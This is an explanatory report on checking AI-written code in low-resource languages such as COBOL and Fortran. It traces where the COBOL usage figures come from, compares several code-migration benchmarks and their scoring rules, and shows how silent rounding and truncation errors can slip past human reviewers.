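# Verification and human review of AI-generated code in low-resource programming languages

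## What is a low-resource programming language, and what still runs on one?

A low-resource programming language is one with little public code and documentation for an artificial intelligence (AI) model to learn from. AI models write code best in languages such as Python and Java, which have an enormous amount of public code. Banks, airlines, government departments and research laboratories also depend on programs in COBOL, Fortran and mainframe assembler, which have far less public code and fewer and fewer people who can read them. When a model writes or rewrites one of these programs, someone has to check whether it is correct before it is used for tasks such as processing payments or booking flights.

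### How a model learns a language

A language model learns programming much as it learns English. During training, it processes a vast quantity of text, including source code, manuals and forum discussions, and predicts each next fragment from what came before. Each wrong prediction leads to a small correction of the model's internal numbers. After enough Python, its predictions follow Python's grammar, common library functions and programmers' habits, without anyone having typed in the rules. A model's skill in a language therefore depends heavily on how much of that language its developers could collect. Much of what they collect comes from public sites such as GitHub, where programmers publish their projects in folders called repositories.

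Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, counted the public GitHub repositories for nine languages on 2 July 2025:

| Language | Public repositories | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21.5 million | high-resource |
| Java | 18.7 million | high-resource |
| R | 981,000 | low-resource |
| Lua | 517,000 | low-resource |
| Haskell | 155,000 | low-resource |
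| Julia | 81,000 | low-resource |
| Racket | 22,200 | low-resource |
| Gleam | 2,900 | no-resource |
| MoonBit | 400 | no-resource |

A no-resource language is one that was absent or almost absent from a model's training data. Gleam reached its first stable version on 4 March 2024. The MoonBit compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program and rejects code that breaks the language's rules, came out that December. GitHub had only 560 Gleam repositories and 7 MoonBit repositories before March 2024, the latest known training data cutoff for the models in the study. Whether a language is no-resource depends on the model, since one trained two years later may have been trained on a fair amount of Gleam. Companies' in-house languages are more likely to remain no-resource, because their code may never become public.

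Repository counts are a rough measure because a student's abandoned exercise counts the same as a large working system. When Giagnorio and colleagues counted only repositories that at least about ten users had starred to show interest, R had about 18,000 and Lua 19,000, although R has nearly twice as many repositories overall. The boundaries between the classes are also set by convention. Researchers call both R and Racket low-resource, although R has 44 times as many repositories.

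A language can be low-resource even if many people use it. *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation...* (Joel, Wu and Fard, 2024) defines low-resource languages by their limited availability online and includes Rust, which had about 3.5 million developers. It also lists COBOL and Fortran among the widely used languages that research on AI coding has mostly overlooked.

COBOL and Fortran are legacy languages, meaning old languages that working systems still use but that people seldom choose for new ones. The label reflects age and fashion, and is a poor guide to how much code exists. Gleam code is scarce because the language is new and few people have used it. COBOL dates from 1959–60, and organisations have written billions of lines of it, but nearly all of them sit on the private computers of banks, insurers and government agencies. A model can learn COBOL's grammar from textbooks, manuals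 and the modest amount of public code. However, its training data almost certainly doesn't include the programs a given bank runs, or the record layouts and naming habits that the bank's programmers settled on decades ago.

### Mainframes, batch runs and online transactions

Most of this private COBOL runs on mainframes, large central computers built to process large numbers of transactions reliably. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *COBOL still runs critical business systems* that a mainframe can run several languages and that COBOL can run on other computers, though people often treat the machine and the language as one thing.

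Mainframes mainly handle two kinds of work, batch runs and online transactions. A batch run is a scheduled sequence of jobs, often overnight, that processes many records together. A bank's run might sort the day's payments, post them to customers' accounts, calculate interest and print statements, with each job reading the file written by the previous one. An online transaction is a single request that needs an immediate answer, such as a cash withdrawal. ("Online" is an older usage that does not imply the internet.) The program finds the account, checks the balance, deducts the money and replies, usually within a second. If any step fails, the system has to undo the steps already completed. An error in a batch program can affect every account in the file before anyone arrives in the morning, while an error in an online program affects customers immediately, one at a time.

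COBOL does both kinds of work in banks. An April 2017 Reuters report, reprinted by Firstpost as *Banks scramble to fix old systems as IT 'cowboys' ride into sunset* (2017), listed deposit accounts, cheque clearing, card networks, cash machines, mortgage servicing and loan ledgers among the services that depend on it. The language suits accounts because its programs resemble English sentences, with verbs such as ADD and MOVE, and its built-in decimal arithmetic uses a fixed number of places, so it represents cents exactly. The programmer declares the size of every field in advance. For example, "PIC 9(3)" describes a number of up to three digits.

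The Transaction Processing Facility (TPF), an IBM mainframe operating system used for airline reservations, descends from software IBM built for airlines in the 1960s. It is designed to answer huge numbers of very short requests. When an agent or a website asks for two seats on a flight, a TPF program fetches the flight's seat record, reduces the count, writes the passengers' booking record and replies. Programmers wrote the older TPF applications in assembler, a language in which each line corresponds to roughly one processor instruction. The programmer, rather than a compiler, decides which value goes in which of the processor's few storage slots and which bytes of memory hold the passenger's name. Assembler written for TPF also relies on that system's own conventions, so a general knowledge of assembler is not enough to read it. Later versions also accept C and C++, and some airlines and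 booking companies have left TPF altogether. IBM still offers the current version, z/TPF, for its mainframes.

Outsiders easily mistake one language for another. A terminal screen doesn't show which language the system behind it is written in, but an engineer quoted by Wealthsimple took the green-on-black screens of airline booking agents as a sure sign of COBOL.

Scientists and engineers use Fortran, which IBM released in 1957. It is well suited to arithmetic on large grids of numbers. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into cells and calculates the pressure, wind and moisture in each cell at each short time step. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, lists the safety analysis of nuclear reactors as another current use. Fortran code is easier to find than COBOL code because scientists publish some of their code, and researchers still write new programs in Fortran.

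### Where the COBOL percentages come from

Almost every account of COBOL's importance includes the same three figures: it supports over 40% of online banking systems, 80% of in-person card transactions and 95% of cash machine (ATM) transactions. OpenAI's *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages* (October 2026) repeats them and links to IBM's *What is COBOL?* as its source. The April 2024 version of the IBM page (China and Goodwin, 2024) cites a December 2023 PCMag column for them in a footnote. According to Skinner's *Anyone want to hire an old man who knows COBOL?* (2024), that column cited a 2022 paper in the *International Journal of Advanced Research in Science, Communication and Technology*.

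The figures are older than that paper. TechRadar's *The programming language that doesn’t want to die* credits them to Reuters, and Skinner, who comments on banking technology, cited 43% in 2017, the year of the Reuters report. The report's text contains none of the three shares, but they may have been in the accompanying charts, which Skinner singled out in *What a load of COBOLx* (2017). Increment's *It’s COBOL all the way down* attributes the cash machine and in-person figures to companies whose business is maintaining COBOL systems.

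One such company was Micro Focus, which sold COBOL compilers and tools and was circulating both the 95% and the 80% figures in 2009, for the language's fiftieth birthday. *COBOL at 50* (Woodie, 2009) describes an online survey of 2,397 American adults from the same campaign. The company concluded from it that the average person uses COBOL at least 13 times a day. The survey also found that only 23% of Americans knew what COBOL was. Respondents could report their phone calls, purchases and train journeys, but they probably couldn't say which language processed them.

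The blog Cobsolete, whose author is openly hostile to COBOL, traces the 95% figure further back, to a 1997 survey of 421 mainframe users by the research firm Datapro. Part of this reconstruction is guesswork, but if it is right, the figure was the share of mainframe owners handling card payments who used their mainframes to do it, not a share of the world's transactions. The blog's own estimate, a maximum of 40% of card payments, is even weaker. It divides 10,000 mainframes by 25,000 banks as though every bank handled the same number of payments, but the largest banks handle far more and are the most likely to own a mainframe.

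Sources have used the 43% figure to measure different things. Skinner applied it to the global financial system, TechRadar to US banking systems, and EY (2019) to the share of US banks that still use COBOL. A bank with one remaining COBOL program counts in EY's version but adds little to the others. IBM changed the figure to "more than 40%" of online banking systems. The IBM page also says that $3 billion of commerce passes through COBOL each day, a thousandth of Reuters' $3 trillion, and has said so since at least April 2024.

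The cash machine and in-person shares are at least 17 years old, and possibly nearly 30. They were passed on by sellers of COBOL products, and none of the accounts that repeat them includes a method. The 43% figure is at least nine years old and no better documented. Estimates of the amount of COBOL code are just as uncertain. *Continued Relevance of COBOL in Business and Academia* (Carr and Kizior) repeated a 1997 figure of nearly 200 billion lines; *What is COBOL modernization?* (Caballar and Stryker, 2025) gives 250 billion; and a Micro Focus survey, reported in TechRadar's *This ancient programming language is way more common than we all thought*, put the total at more than 800 billion. Nobody can settle the number because most COBOL runs in private companies or in agencies that have no duty to disclose it, as the journalist Glenn Fleishman explained in Marketplace's *The 65-year-old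 computer system at the heart of American business* (2024).

COBOL matters to banks. A survey of 200 UK banks, reported by TechRound, found that 16% still use software from the 1960s and nearly 40% run code from the 1970s. The survey did not measure how much of that code is COBOL, but one respondent quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK banks still run software code written more than 60 years ago* said that major core systems from the 1970s still use COBOL.

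### Why public code and experts run short together

Employers have complained of a shortage of COBOL programmers for more than twenty years. In Carr and Kizior's survey at the end of 2002, over 35% of computing managers saw too few people with adequate COBOL skills, and 18% saw too many. They also found that median yearly enrolment in college COBOL courses had fallen from 40 students to about 30 since 1999. Only 208 of the 4,700 managers and executives they approached replied, so the managers' percentages are uncertain. Ten years later, in a Computerworld survey that Skinner cites, 46% of computing professionals saw a growing shortage, and half put the average age of their COBOL staff at 45 or more.

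A firm can depend on a single person to maintain its COBOL software. Fortune (2023) described Superior Welding Supply, an Iowa firm whose only in-house COBOL expert died just before its software crashed in 2021. The firm called Bill Hinshaw, then around 80, whose company of mostly veteran programmers takes such emergency calls. Hinshaw had told Reuters in 2017 that some of the software he wrote for banks in the 1970s was still running. The original programmers rarely wrote handbooks, and COBOL systems differ so much that knowing the language is not enough to maintain one.

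Some evidence counts against a shortage of COBOL developers. IBM told Reuters that it had trained more than 180,000 of them over 12 years. In a 2025 survey by Kyndryl, a supplier of computing services, 70% of business and technology leaders had difficulty finding people to modernise mainframes, but Nordqvist notes that they named AI, cloud and integration skills more often than old languages alone. Many of those who warn of a shortage also sell a remedy for it. The scarcest skill is probably knowledge of a particular system, which no course can teach.

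The two shortages have common causes. When few organisations choose a language for new work, students have little reason to learn it, and hobbyists and start-ups publish little code in it. When the existing code is private, newcomers cannot study it and developers cannot train models on it. Experts who solve a problem inside a bank don't usually post the answer on a public forum. Cosine, a company that trains coding models, reports that niche and legacy languages combine sparse training data, retiring experts and code that is hard to verify.

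Low-resource languages tend to have few people who can check a model's work, but there are exceptions. The survey by Joel and colleagues counts Rust as low-resource, yet it has millions of developers who can do this. Gleam has few experts, but its creator still works on it and checked a sample of 50 Gleam test problems for Giagnorio and colleagues, which nobody can do for a settlement program whose author retired in 1995.

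### Verification and review

Verification means gathering evidence that code is right, such as from a compiler, tests, a mathematical proof, or running an old and a new program on the same data. Review means a person reading the code, and it is one source of that evidence. The strictest form is line-by-line review, in which someone other than the author reads every changed line before release.

Verification and human review catch different errors. Suppose a model rewrites a COBOL program that calculates interest on savings. The bank can run both versions on last month's accounts and compare the results to the cent without anyone having to read COBOL. If a field in the new version is one digit too short, the results will differ at the first balance too large for it, though a tired reader might miss the error in the code. But if the old program has a special rule for 29 February that the new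 one omits, a comparison using October's accounts can't detect the omission, while a person who reads and understands the old code can.

A shortage of experts weakens review most directly, but it also weakens testing, because a tester needs to know the correct output. Nordqvist points out that some of the rules in these systems may be fully expressed only in the code and in the records it has processed. For those rules, the old program is the only specification, including any mistakes it contains.

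## How well do current AI models write code in these languages?

By the autumn of 2026, the best AI models wrote working COBOL and Fortran far more often than their predecessors. But results depend heavily on the test. One OpenAI model scored 97.9% on the company's own test of converting COBOL programs to another language, and about 70% on the COBOL part of another company's test the same month.

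All these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of programming tasks with tests. A benchmark's builders work out the correct output for each test in advance, which someone testing an old bank program often can't do. The usual score is pass@1, the share of tasks for which a model's first attempt passes all the tests. A program that passes five of six tests counts as a failure, just like one that doesn't run.

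### Short exercises in COBOL

In March 2024, the company Bloop released COBOLEval, apparently the first public benchmark for AI-written COBOL, along with its own COBOL models. Bloop adapted 146 short exercises from HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems (Gordon-Hall, 2024, *Evaluating LLMs on COBOL*). One exercise is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. Each exercise has about six tests.

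Python exercises don't translate directly into COBOL. COBOL has no variable-length lists, so Bloop gave every list room for 100 entries. A COBOL program also declares its working variables before the section that describes its inputs, but the model needs the input descriptions first. Bloop therefore reversed the two sections in the prompt and moved the model's text to the correct place afterwards. The models' training data contained few programs laid out this way, so the format may have caused some of the failures.

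GPT-4, the best general-purpose model in the test, solved 8.9% of the COBOL exercises, compared with 67% of the Python originals. (Gordon-Hall's text gives GPT-4's score as 10.27%, but his table gives that score to Bloop's own largest model, which he describes as better than GPT-4.) Only 48% of GPT-4's programs compiled. One failed because it left out a keyword that COBOL requires before a function's name. Programs that compiled were still usually wrong. CodeLlama-34b, an open model from Meta, wrote code that compiled 79% of the time but gave the right answers only 2% of the time.

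### The gap between common and rare languages

Giagnorio and colleagues gave models the same problems in all nine languages they studied. They started with 385 problems rated as hard in an existing benchmark, McEval, and had 227 left after removing duplicates, problems without tests and problems that made sense in only one language. ChatGPT drafted the translations, and the researchers corrected them by hand. Each problem in the resulting benchmark, McEval-Hard, describes one function for the model to write.

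The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Pass@1 was about 59–89% in Python and Java, 27–84% in the five low-resource languages, and 0–1% in the no-resource languages Gleam and MoonBit. Each range covers several models and languages, and the first two overlap, so a strong model writing in a low-resource language could do better than a weak one writing in Python or Java. Even the strong models scored at most 1% in Gleam and MoonBit because they had seen almost no code in either language, although extra training on the little code available later raised some scores above 25%.

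The training data for GPT-4o and o3-mini ends in October 2023, and OpenAI has since released its GPT-6 models, so the percentages describe an earlier generation. The result for no-resource languages may be less outdated, at least for companies' unpublished in-house languages. Newer models may learn such a language from its manual more quickly, but these scores don't show whether they do. The study did not include COBOL or Fortran.

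### COBOL-Coder, a model trained for the language

*COBOL-Coder* (Dau, Tan and colleagues, April 2026) addresses the shortage of COBOL code by collecting and cleaning what exists and generating more. The researchers, from Concordia University in Montreal and FPT Software, a Vietnamese software services company, further trained Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, on COBOL.

They started with COBOL files from GitHub and discarded near-duplicates, corrupted files, and files with fewer than 20 or more than 50,000 lines. This left 40,829 files, many of which didn't compile, some because they relied on missing files. The researchers ran each file through GnuCOBOL, a free COBOL compiler, and sent the failures to GPT-4o with the error messages. GPT-4o had up to three attempts to repair each one. In the end, 31,492 files compiled.

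That is a small amount of training material, so the researchers also had GPT-4o translate Java programs into COBOL. After the same compiling and repairing, they had 279,536 pairs of programs. They filtered these in two steps:

- An AI model scored each pair from 0 to 1 for how well the COBOL matched the Java, and the researchers kept pairs that scored above 0.6.
- A model translated the COBOL back into Java, and the researchers kept the pair only if the new Java scored above 0.7 for similarity to the original.

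About 62% of the pairs, 173,042, passed both filters. Neither filter ran the translated programs to check their results. Two programs can look alike but calculate different totals, so some wrong COBOL probably stayed in the training data. The researchers also turned textbooks, tutorials and technical websites into 153,415 questions and answers.

COBOL-Coder's training still made a large difference. The larger of its two models solved 49.3% of the COBOLEval exercises, compared with 2.7% for the Qwen model it was built on and 16.4% for GPT-4o. But it solved only two of the 46 tasks in COBOLCodeBench, which are harder and closer to business work, such as financial calculations and reports.

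Dau and colleagues also retested GPT-4 on COBOLEval. It scored 15.75%, nearly twice Bloop's figure, although only 24% of its programs compiled this time. The two teams may have used different prompts or versions of GPT-4. Small differences between scores from different teams therefore mean little, even on the same benchmark.

For translation, the researchers built a set of 143 exercises with a COBOL version and a Java version of each. The pass@1 scores were very different in the two directions:

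| Model | COBOL to Java | Java to COBOL |
|---|---|---|
| COBOL-Coder (larger model) | 83.9% | 34.9% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 89.5% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 85.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-4 | 72.7% | 1.7% |

GPT-4o could rewrite a short COBOL program in Java but could hardly write any COBOL. Special training helped most with writing COBOL. At translating COBOL into Java, two general models did slightly better than the specially trained COBOL-Coder. A bank may therefore still be able to use a model to move a COBOL system to Java, even if the model is too weak to maintain that system.

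However, the COBOL-to-Java scores probably overstate the models' ability. The exercises come from HumanEval, whose solutions have been public for years, so a model may have recalled an answer. AI models also drafted the COBOL versions, which people then corrected. These programs are short and tidy, unlike forty-year-old bank code.

Dau and colleagues also asked three COBOL developers from their professional network, with one to three, five to ten and more than ten years' experience, to judge the models' work. Each developer ranked solutions from COBOL-Coder, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for ten tasks, without knowing which model wrote each one. They considered correctness, readability and whether the code followed normal COBOL practice. COBOL-Coder came first in all three Java-to-COBOL tasks and first or joint first in most of the five tasks that asked for new COBOL. The developers found its programs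 better structured and closer to what companies write. With only three participants, these results are closer to expert opinion than to measurement. A top-ranked program may also still be unfit for release, because the developers only ranked the three programs against each other.

### Longer tasks on legacy code

Maintaining a legacy system involves much more than writing a short function. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026) tests coding agents, which are AI models that write code, run it with tools and revise it in a loop. It was published on 1 April 2026 for Factory, which sells a coding agent called Droid. Of its hundreds of tasks, 46% are in COBOL, 32% are in Java 7 (an old version of Java), and the rest are in BASIC, C, Fortran and assembly language. An agent receives instructions, source files and data, and must produce a program that passes tests it can't see.

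Across 12 combinations of model and agent, overall pass rates ranged from 16.9% to 42.5%. The same models scored above 70% on two well-known benchmarks of modern software work. GPT-5.3-Codex did best both overall and in COBOL, where it passed 34.8% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the best in Java 7 but passed only 18.1% of tasks in COBOL. There were 44 tasks that no model solved, and 31 of those were in COBOL.

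Agents also succeeded about twice as often at fixing faults as at writing new code, and about twice as often at writing new code as at migration, which means moving a working program to another language or platform. Tchourakov and colleagues describe success at both fixing faults and writing new code in COBOL as "near zero", which is hard to reconcile with the 34.8% that GPT-5.3-Codex achieved in COBOL overall. Without a full breakdown, the overall figure is safer to use.

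On Legacy-Bench, agents rarely succeeded in migrating COBOL to Java, Rust or C++, whereas GPT-4o, a much older model, translated 85% of Dau and colleagues' exercises from COBOL to Java. This is probably because Legacy-Bench tasks are larger and stricter. A HumanEval exercise takes a few values and returns a result, while a Legacy-Bench program may have to read records in a mainframe character code, apply industry charging rules and write several files in which every field has an exact width. Fortran was easier to migrate than COBOL. Agents succeeded much more often at converting Fortran to C++ than at writing new Fortran, and Dau and colleagues found the same difference between reading and writing in COBOL.

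Legacy-Bench ran on ordinary computers with GnuCOBOL and, as it acknowledges, only approximated mainframe features such as job scheduling and transaction processing. Its assembly tasks are for x86, the processor family used in most PCs, so they don't measure how well models handle the mainframe assembler in older airline systems. Factory, which has a commercial interest in the result, also reported that Droid did better than the model developers' own agents when both used the same model.

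### OpenAI's tests of October 2026

On 19 October 2026, OpenAI published two new tests of its models in low-resource languages. OpenAI designed both tests and sells access to the models. It said developers and business customers had reported that coding models often struggled with these languages. Miranda (2026), in *ChatGPT ya programa en COBOL*, reports that OpenAI had trained its models specifically to write and migrate code in these languages.

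One test, MultiLangBench, asks a model to build a database engine from scratch in each of 20 programming languages. The engine has to be compatible with SQLite, a small, free database program found in most phones and web browsers. It must interpret queries, store records and find them again, so the task is much larger than any HumanEval exercise. Miranda gives these success rates:

| Language | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
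|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 26.8% | 87.4% |
| COBOL | 10.9% | 72.1% |
| Fortran | 21.4% | 83.5% |

GPT-6 Astra also scored close to 90% in Visual Basic. The COBOL score improved by more than 60 percentage points but was still about 15 points below the average.

Miranda's article doesn't define "success rate". There is only one engine to build in each language, so 72.1% could be the share of tests that the COBOL engine passed or the share of repeated attempts that succeeded. Neither would measure how often the model writes ordinary COBOL programs correctly.

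Large models are also probably more familiar with SQLite than with most software, because its source code and detailed documentation are public and were likely in their training data. MultiLangBench therefore measures how well a model can implement a well-known design in a less well-known language, whereas a bank's interest rules may exist only in its own programs.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* has a similar limitation, which its makers acknowledge. Its public ranking combines results in Go and Ada, a low-resource language, so it can't show how much worse the models are at Ada. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, developed this benchmark with METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. A model has to rebuild an existing open-source program without seeing its source code, and the new program's output must match the original's exactly. For the ranking, models usually write each program in both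 languages. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours at a cost of $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best AI-written versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests. Epoch AI considers this nearly perfect, but it doesn't count as a full solution.

OpenAI's other test is closer to work a bank might want done. A model receives a COBOL application and has to migrate it to C++, Java, Kotlin, Python or Rust without changing its behaviour. OpenAI runs hidden tests and compares the visible output byte by byte, so an extra space is enough to fail. A migration counts as successful only if it passes every test.

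GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 86.6% of migrations at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much the model works through a problem before answering. With more effort, it succeeded in 97.9%. The improvement came from extra computing, not from a newer model. Dau and colleagues' paper also reports a figure of 97.9%, but that is the share of COBOL-Coder's Java translations that compiled.

A result of 97.9% is remarkable by this strict standard, but it doesn't show how long the programs were or how many tests each had to pass. A program with ten tests is much easier to get completely right than one with 400.

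### The same model on another company's test

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, tested many of the same models that month. Its *Code Migration* benchmark (2026) uses 40 existing programs. Thirty are open-source tools in modern languages, and a model must rewrite each in four other languages, for a total of 120 migrations. The other ten are COBOL systems, some open-source and some created for the benchmark, which the model must rewrite in Java. These systems include batch runs, terminal screens and stored data.

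Each model works without an internet connection. Vals AI then runs hidden tests on the result, roughly 100 to 400 for each migration between modern languages. A submission scores zero if a separate check finds that it merely wraps the original program or has the expected answers written into it. The main score is the average share of tests passed. This is more lenient than OpenAI's rule, because a program that passes 90 out of 100 tests still scores 90%.

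On 29 October 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was first with 69.8%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 68.2% and GPT-6 Astra with 67.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol, which got 97.9% in OpenAI's test, scored 65.1%.

These totals are mostly about modern languages, but the COBOL score can be worked out from them. The modern-language programs make up three quarters of the total and the COBOL systems one quarter, so the COBOL score is four times the total minus three times the modern-language score. For GPT-6.1 Sol this gives:

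4 × 65.12 − 3 × 63.5 ≈ 70%

The same calculation gives almost exactly 70% for eight of the ten highest-ranked models and for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ranked seventeenth and cost less than a dollar per task. The exceptions in the top ten are GPT-6 Astra, with about 68%, and Claude Fable 5, with about 40%. Models that differ so much in ability would not normally get the same score. The most likely explanation is that the models at 70% passed nearly all the tests for seven of the ten COBOL systems and almost none for the other three. Those three systems may be very hard, or something may be wrong with their tests. Vals AI has since replaced this version of the benchmark with one that has revised tests, so the 70% may be too low.

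The modern-language results depend heavily on the scoring rule. GPT-6 Astra passed at least half the tests in 89 of the 120 migrations, but it didn't pass every test in any of them, so it would have scored zero on this part of the benchmark under OpenAI's rule. When Vals AI wrote its commentary, Claude Fable 5 was the only model that had completely reproduced any of these programs, succeeding in 6 of 120 attempts.

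Both results can be correct, because the companies used different programs and tests. A bank therefore can't assume either percentage applies to its own systems. It would need to try the model on a sample of its own programs, with tests at least as strict as OpenAI's.

### What a 97.9% success rate would leave wrong

Suppose a bank has 10,000 COBOL programs no harder than those in OpenAI's test, and GPT-6.1 Sol migrates 97.9% of them correctly. The model would migrate the other 210 incorrectly. At low reasoning effort, where the success rate was 86.6%, it would migrate 1,340 incorrectly.

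OpenAI knows which migrations failed in the benchmark because it wrote tests with the correct answers. The bank wouldn't know which of its programs were faulty, since a faulty program may still compile, run and produce a plausible statement. It would have to check all 10,000 programs to find the 210 faulty ones.

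## What mistakes do models make, and which of them pass unnoticed?

Some errors are much easier to notice than others. A compile error makes the compiler reject the program, so nobody can run it. A crash happens when a running program encounters something it can't handle and stops, usually with a message. A silent error lets the program finish normally but makes some of its results wrong.

Compile errors and crashes are easy to count because each one produces a message. Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, collected 86,726 of them from code that seven models wrote for programming contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. They left out programs that ran but gave wrong answers, because those produce no message and judging them requires knowing what they should do.

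Whether a mistake passes unnoticed depends partly on the language. In Rust, whose compiler is unusually strict, 68% of the errors in the collection were compile errors and the rest were crashes. In Java, only 46% were compile errors. A COBOL compiler is strict about program layout and variable declarations, but it normally allows a program to cut digits off a number without warning.

### Errors that stop compilation

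In April 2026, the team behind COBOL-Coder published a study of compile errors in AI-written COBOL. Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *COBOLAssist*, used Bloop's 146 short exercises. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Bloop's own model, mAInframer-34B, wrote 876 programs, in which the GnuCOBOL compiler found 980 errors. (The study's later counts for the same three models add up to only 720.) A researcher and an experienced COBOL developer sorted the errors independently and agreed on nearly all of them. These were the main types:

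| Type of error | Example | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong program structure | Declaring the same section twice | 35.1% |
| Misused built-in function | Writing N MOD 2 | 17.2% |
| Wrong data type | Putting text in a numeric field | 12.2% |
| Undefined name | Using a variable without declaring it | 11.4% |
| Unclosed block | Leaving out END-IF | 5.6% |

Most of the rest involved missing full stops, misused variables, or variables with the same name as a COBOL keyword.

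The function errors probably carry over from more common languages. For example, models write N MOD 2 to get the remainder after dividing N by 2, which works in Visual Basic, but COBOL requires FUNCTION MOD(N 2). Gordon-Hall had found GPT-4 making the same mistake two years earlier. Models also call functions that COBOL doesn't have, or use real ones as they would be used in another language.

A compiler's error message doesn't always point to the mistake. In one COBOL program, a model declared the LINKAGE SECTION, which describes the data a program receives from other programs, on both line 24 and line 35. COBOL allows only one. The compiler reported an error at the next heading, on line 41, although that heading was correct.

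The study describes misused functions and unclosed blocks as unique to AI-written code because neither appears in a 1974 study of human COBOL errors. But COBOL had no END-IF until 1985 and no built-in functions until 1989, so programmers in 1974 could not have made either mistake. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people avoid these mistakes today.

Mixed dialects are another likely cause of compile errors. When Dau and colleagues collected public COBOL to train COBOL-Coder, they found outdated dialects and differences between compilers. A model trained on such a mixture can easily combine two dialects in one program. These studies also used GnuCOBOL, while a bank's mainframe usually uses IBM's compiler. Some programs that compile with one will fail with the other.

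COBOL's traditional layout, which dates from punched cards, causes both loud and silent errors. Columns 1 to 6 of each line are for line numbers, column 7 marks comments and continued lines, and the program itself goes in columns 8 to 72. If a model starts a statement in column 1, as it would in Python, the result is usually a compile error. Text after column 72 is more dangerous because the compiler ignores it. Suppose a model writes this line with so much indentation that "+ LATE-FEE" falls after column 72:

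```cobol
COMPUTE TOTAL = PRINCIPAL + INTEREST + LATE-FEE
```

The part before column 73 is still valid COBOL. The program compiles and leaves the late fee out of every bill.

COBOLAssist also tested how well models could use the compiler's messages to repair programs that didn't compile, as GPT-4o had done for COBOL-Coder's training files. GPT-4o's errors fell from 243 to 46, while GPT-4o-mini removed about half of its errors and GPT-3.5 only a third. The models were best at fixing wrong data types and undefined names, for which the message usually gives the exact line and a clear description. The most common remaining errors were wrong structures, misused functions and unclosed blocks. To add a missing END-IF, a model has to work out which of several nested blocks is still open, perhaps many lines earlier.

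The repairs raised the share of GPT-4o's programs that compiled from 42% to 96%, but raised the share that passed all their tests only from 16% to 29%. The share that compiled but failed at least one test rose from 25% to 66%. The repairs made some programs correct, but they left many more with faults that the compiler no longer caught and only a test or a reader could find. The gap was even wider for mAInframer-34B's programs. After GPT-4o repaired them, 98% compiled but only 12% were correct.

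### Errors that stop a running program

A crash at least alerts someone. If a COBOL program tries to do arithmetic on a field that contains letters, the mainframe normally stops the job, and the jobs that depend on it wait until someone deals with the problem.

A program can run for years before it meets the data that makes it crash. Nogueira and colleagues found that AI-written code often omitted basic checks on its input, so it worked until the input was unusual. Similarly, Tomassetti points out in *AI RPG Migration Can Compile and Still Break Business Logic* that Java's exact decimal division stops with an error if the answer has endless decimals and the programmer hasn't given a rounding rule.

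Suppose a model translates a bank's monthly interest calculation into Java as balance times yearly rate divided by 12, with no rounding rule. At a yearly rate of 3.75%, the monthly rate is exactly 0.003125, so the result always has a limited number of decimals and the program never crashes. If the bank raises the rate to 4%, a balance of $1,000 earns $3.3333..., and the program crashes because the decimals never end. The same would happen for about two thirds of all balances. Tests at the old rate couldn't have found this fault, however many accounts they covered.

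A COBOL program sometimes keeps running where a programmer might expect a crash. According to IBM's *Enterprise COBOL for z/OS 6.3 Language Reference* (2024), a program that raises zero to a negative power stops unless the programmer has written instructions for that case. But a program that raises a negative number to a fractional power ignores the minus sign, issues a message and continues, so it calculates the square root of −4 as 2.

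### A cent of interest

Many of COBOL's silent errors come from its fixed-size fields. This program calculates one month's interest on a balance of $1,234.56 at 3.75% a year:

```cobol
01  BALANCE     PIC 9(7)V99  VALUE 1234.56.
01  INTEREST    PIC 9(5)V99.

COMPUTE INTEREST = BALANCE * 0.0375 / 12
```

The V in each declaration marks the decimal point, so INTEREST has room for five digits before the point and two after it. The exact answer, 3.858, has one decimal place too many. According to IBM's manual, COBOL cuts off the extra digits unless the programmer has written ROUNDED, so the program stores 3.85.

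A model might translate the calculation into Java like this:

```java
BigDecimal interest = balance
    .multiply(new BigDecimal("0.0375"))
    .divide(new BigDecimal("12"), 2, RoundingMode.HALF_UP);
```

HALF_UP is the rounding people learn at school, where a next digit of 5 or more rounds the number up. The Java version stores 3.86.

Among accounts with varied balances, COBOL cuts off half a cent or more about half the time. At a bank with 10 million accounts, the Java version would pay a cent more than the COBOL version on about 5 million of them, putting the ledger out by about $50,000 a month. If the average account earned about as much as this one, the error would be only 0.13% of the month's interest, so the total would still look normal.

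The Java version is wrong, although it looks more natural. COBOL cuts off extra digits unless the statement includes the word ROUNDED, so nothing in the COBOL line shows that digits are lost. A model trained on a lot of Java code for handling money will probably add the usual rounding.

A reviewer who knows only Java would have good reasons to approve the translation. It uses `BigDecimal`, Java's exact decimal type, instead of binary floating point, which can't represent most amounts in cents exactly. It also keeps two decimal places and states its rounding rule. The translation would be correct if the COBOL line were `COMPUTE INTEREST ROUNDED = BALANCE * 0.0375 / 12`, but the original doesn't include `ROUNDED`. To see the mistake, the reviewer would have to read the original and know that COBOL truncates the result without that word.

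The correct translation uses RoundingMode.DOWN instead of HALF_UP. A Java programmer may mistake this for a bug that cheats customers out of a cent, and a careful reviewer might even change it to HALF_UP. The original programmer may have left out ROUNDED to follow the terms of the account, or may simply have forgotten it. Either way, the bank should know about a change in rounding before making it.

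Intermediate results can cause larger differences. If the old program first stores the monthly rate of 0.003125 in a field with four decimal places, the rate becomes 0.0031 and the interest on the same balance comes to 3.82. A Java version that keeps the full rate gives 3.85 even with RoundingMode.DOWN, so copying the final rounding rule is not enough.

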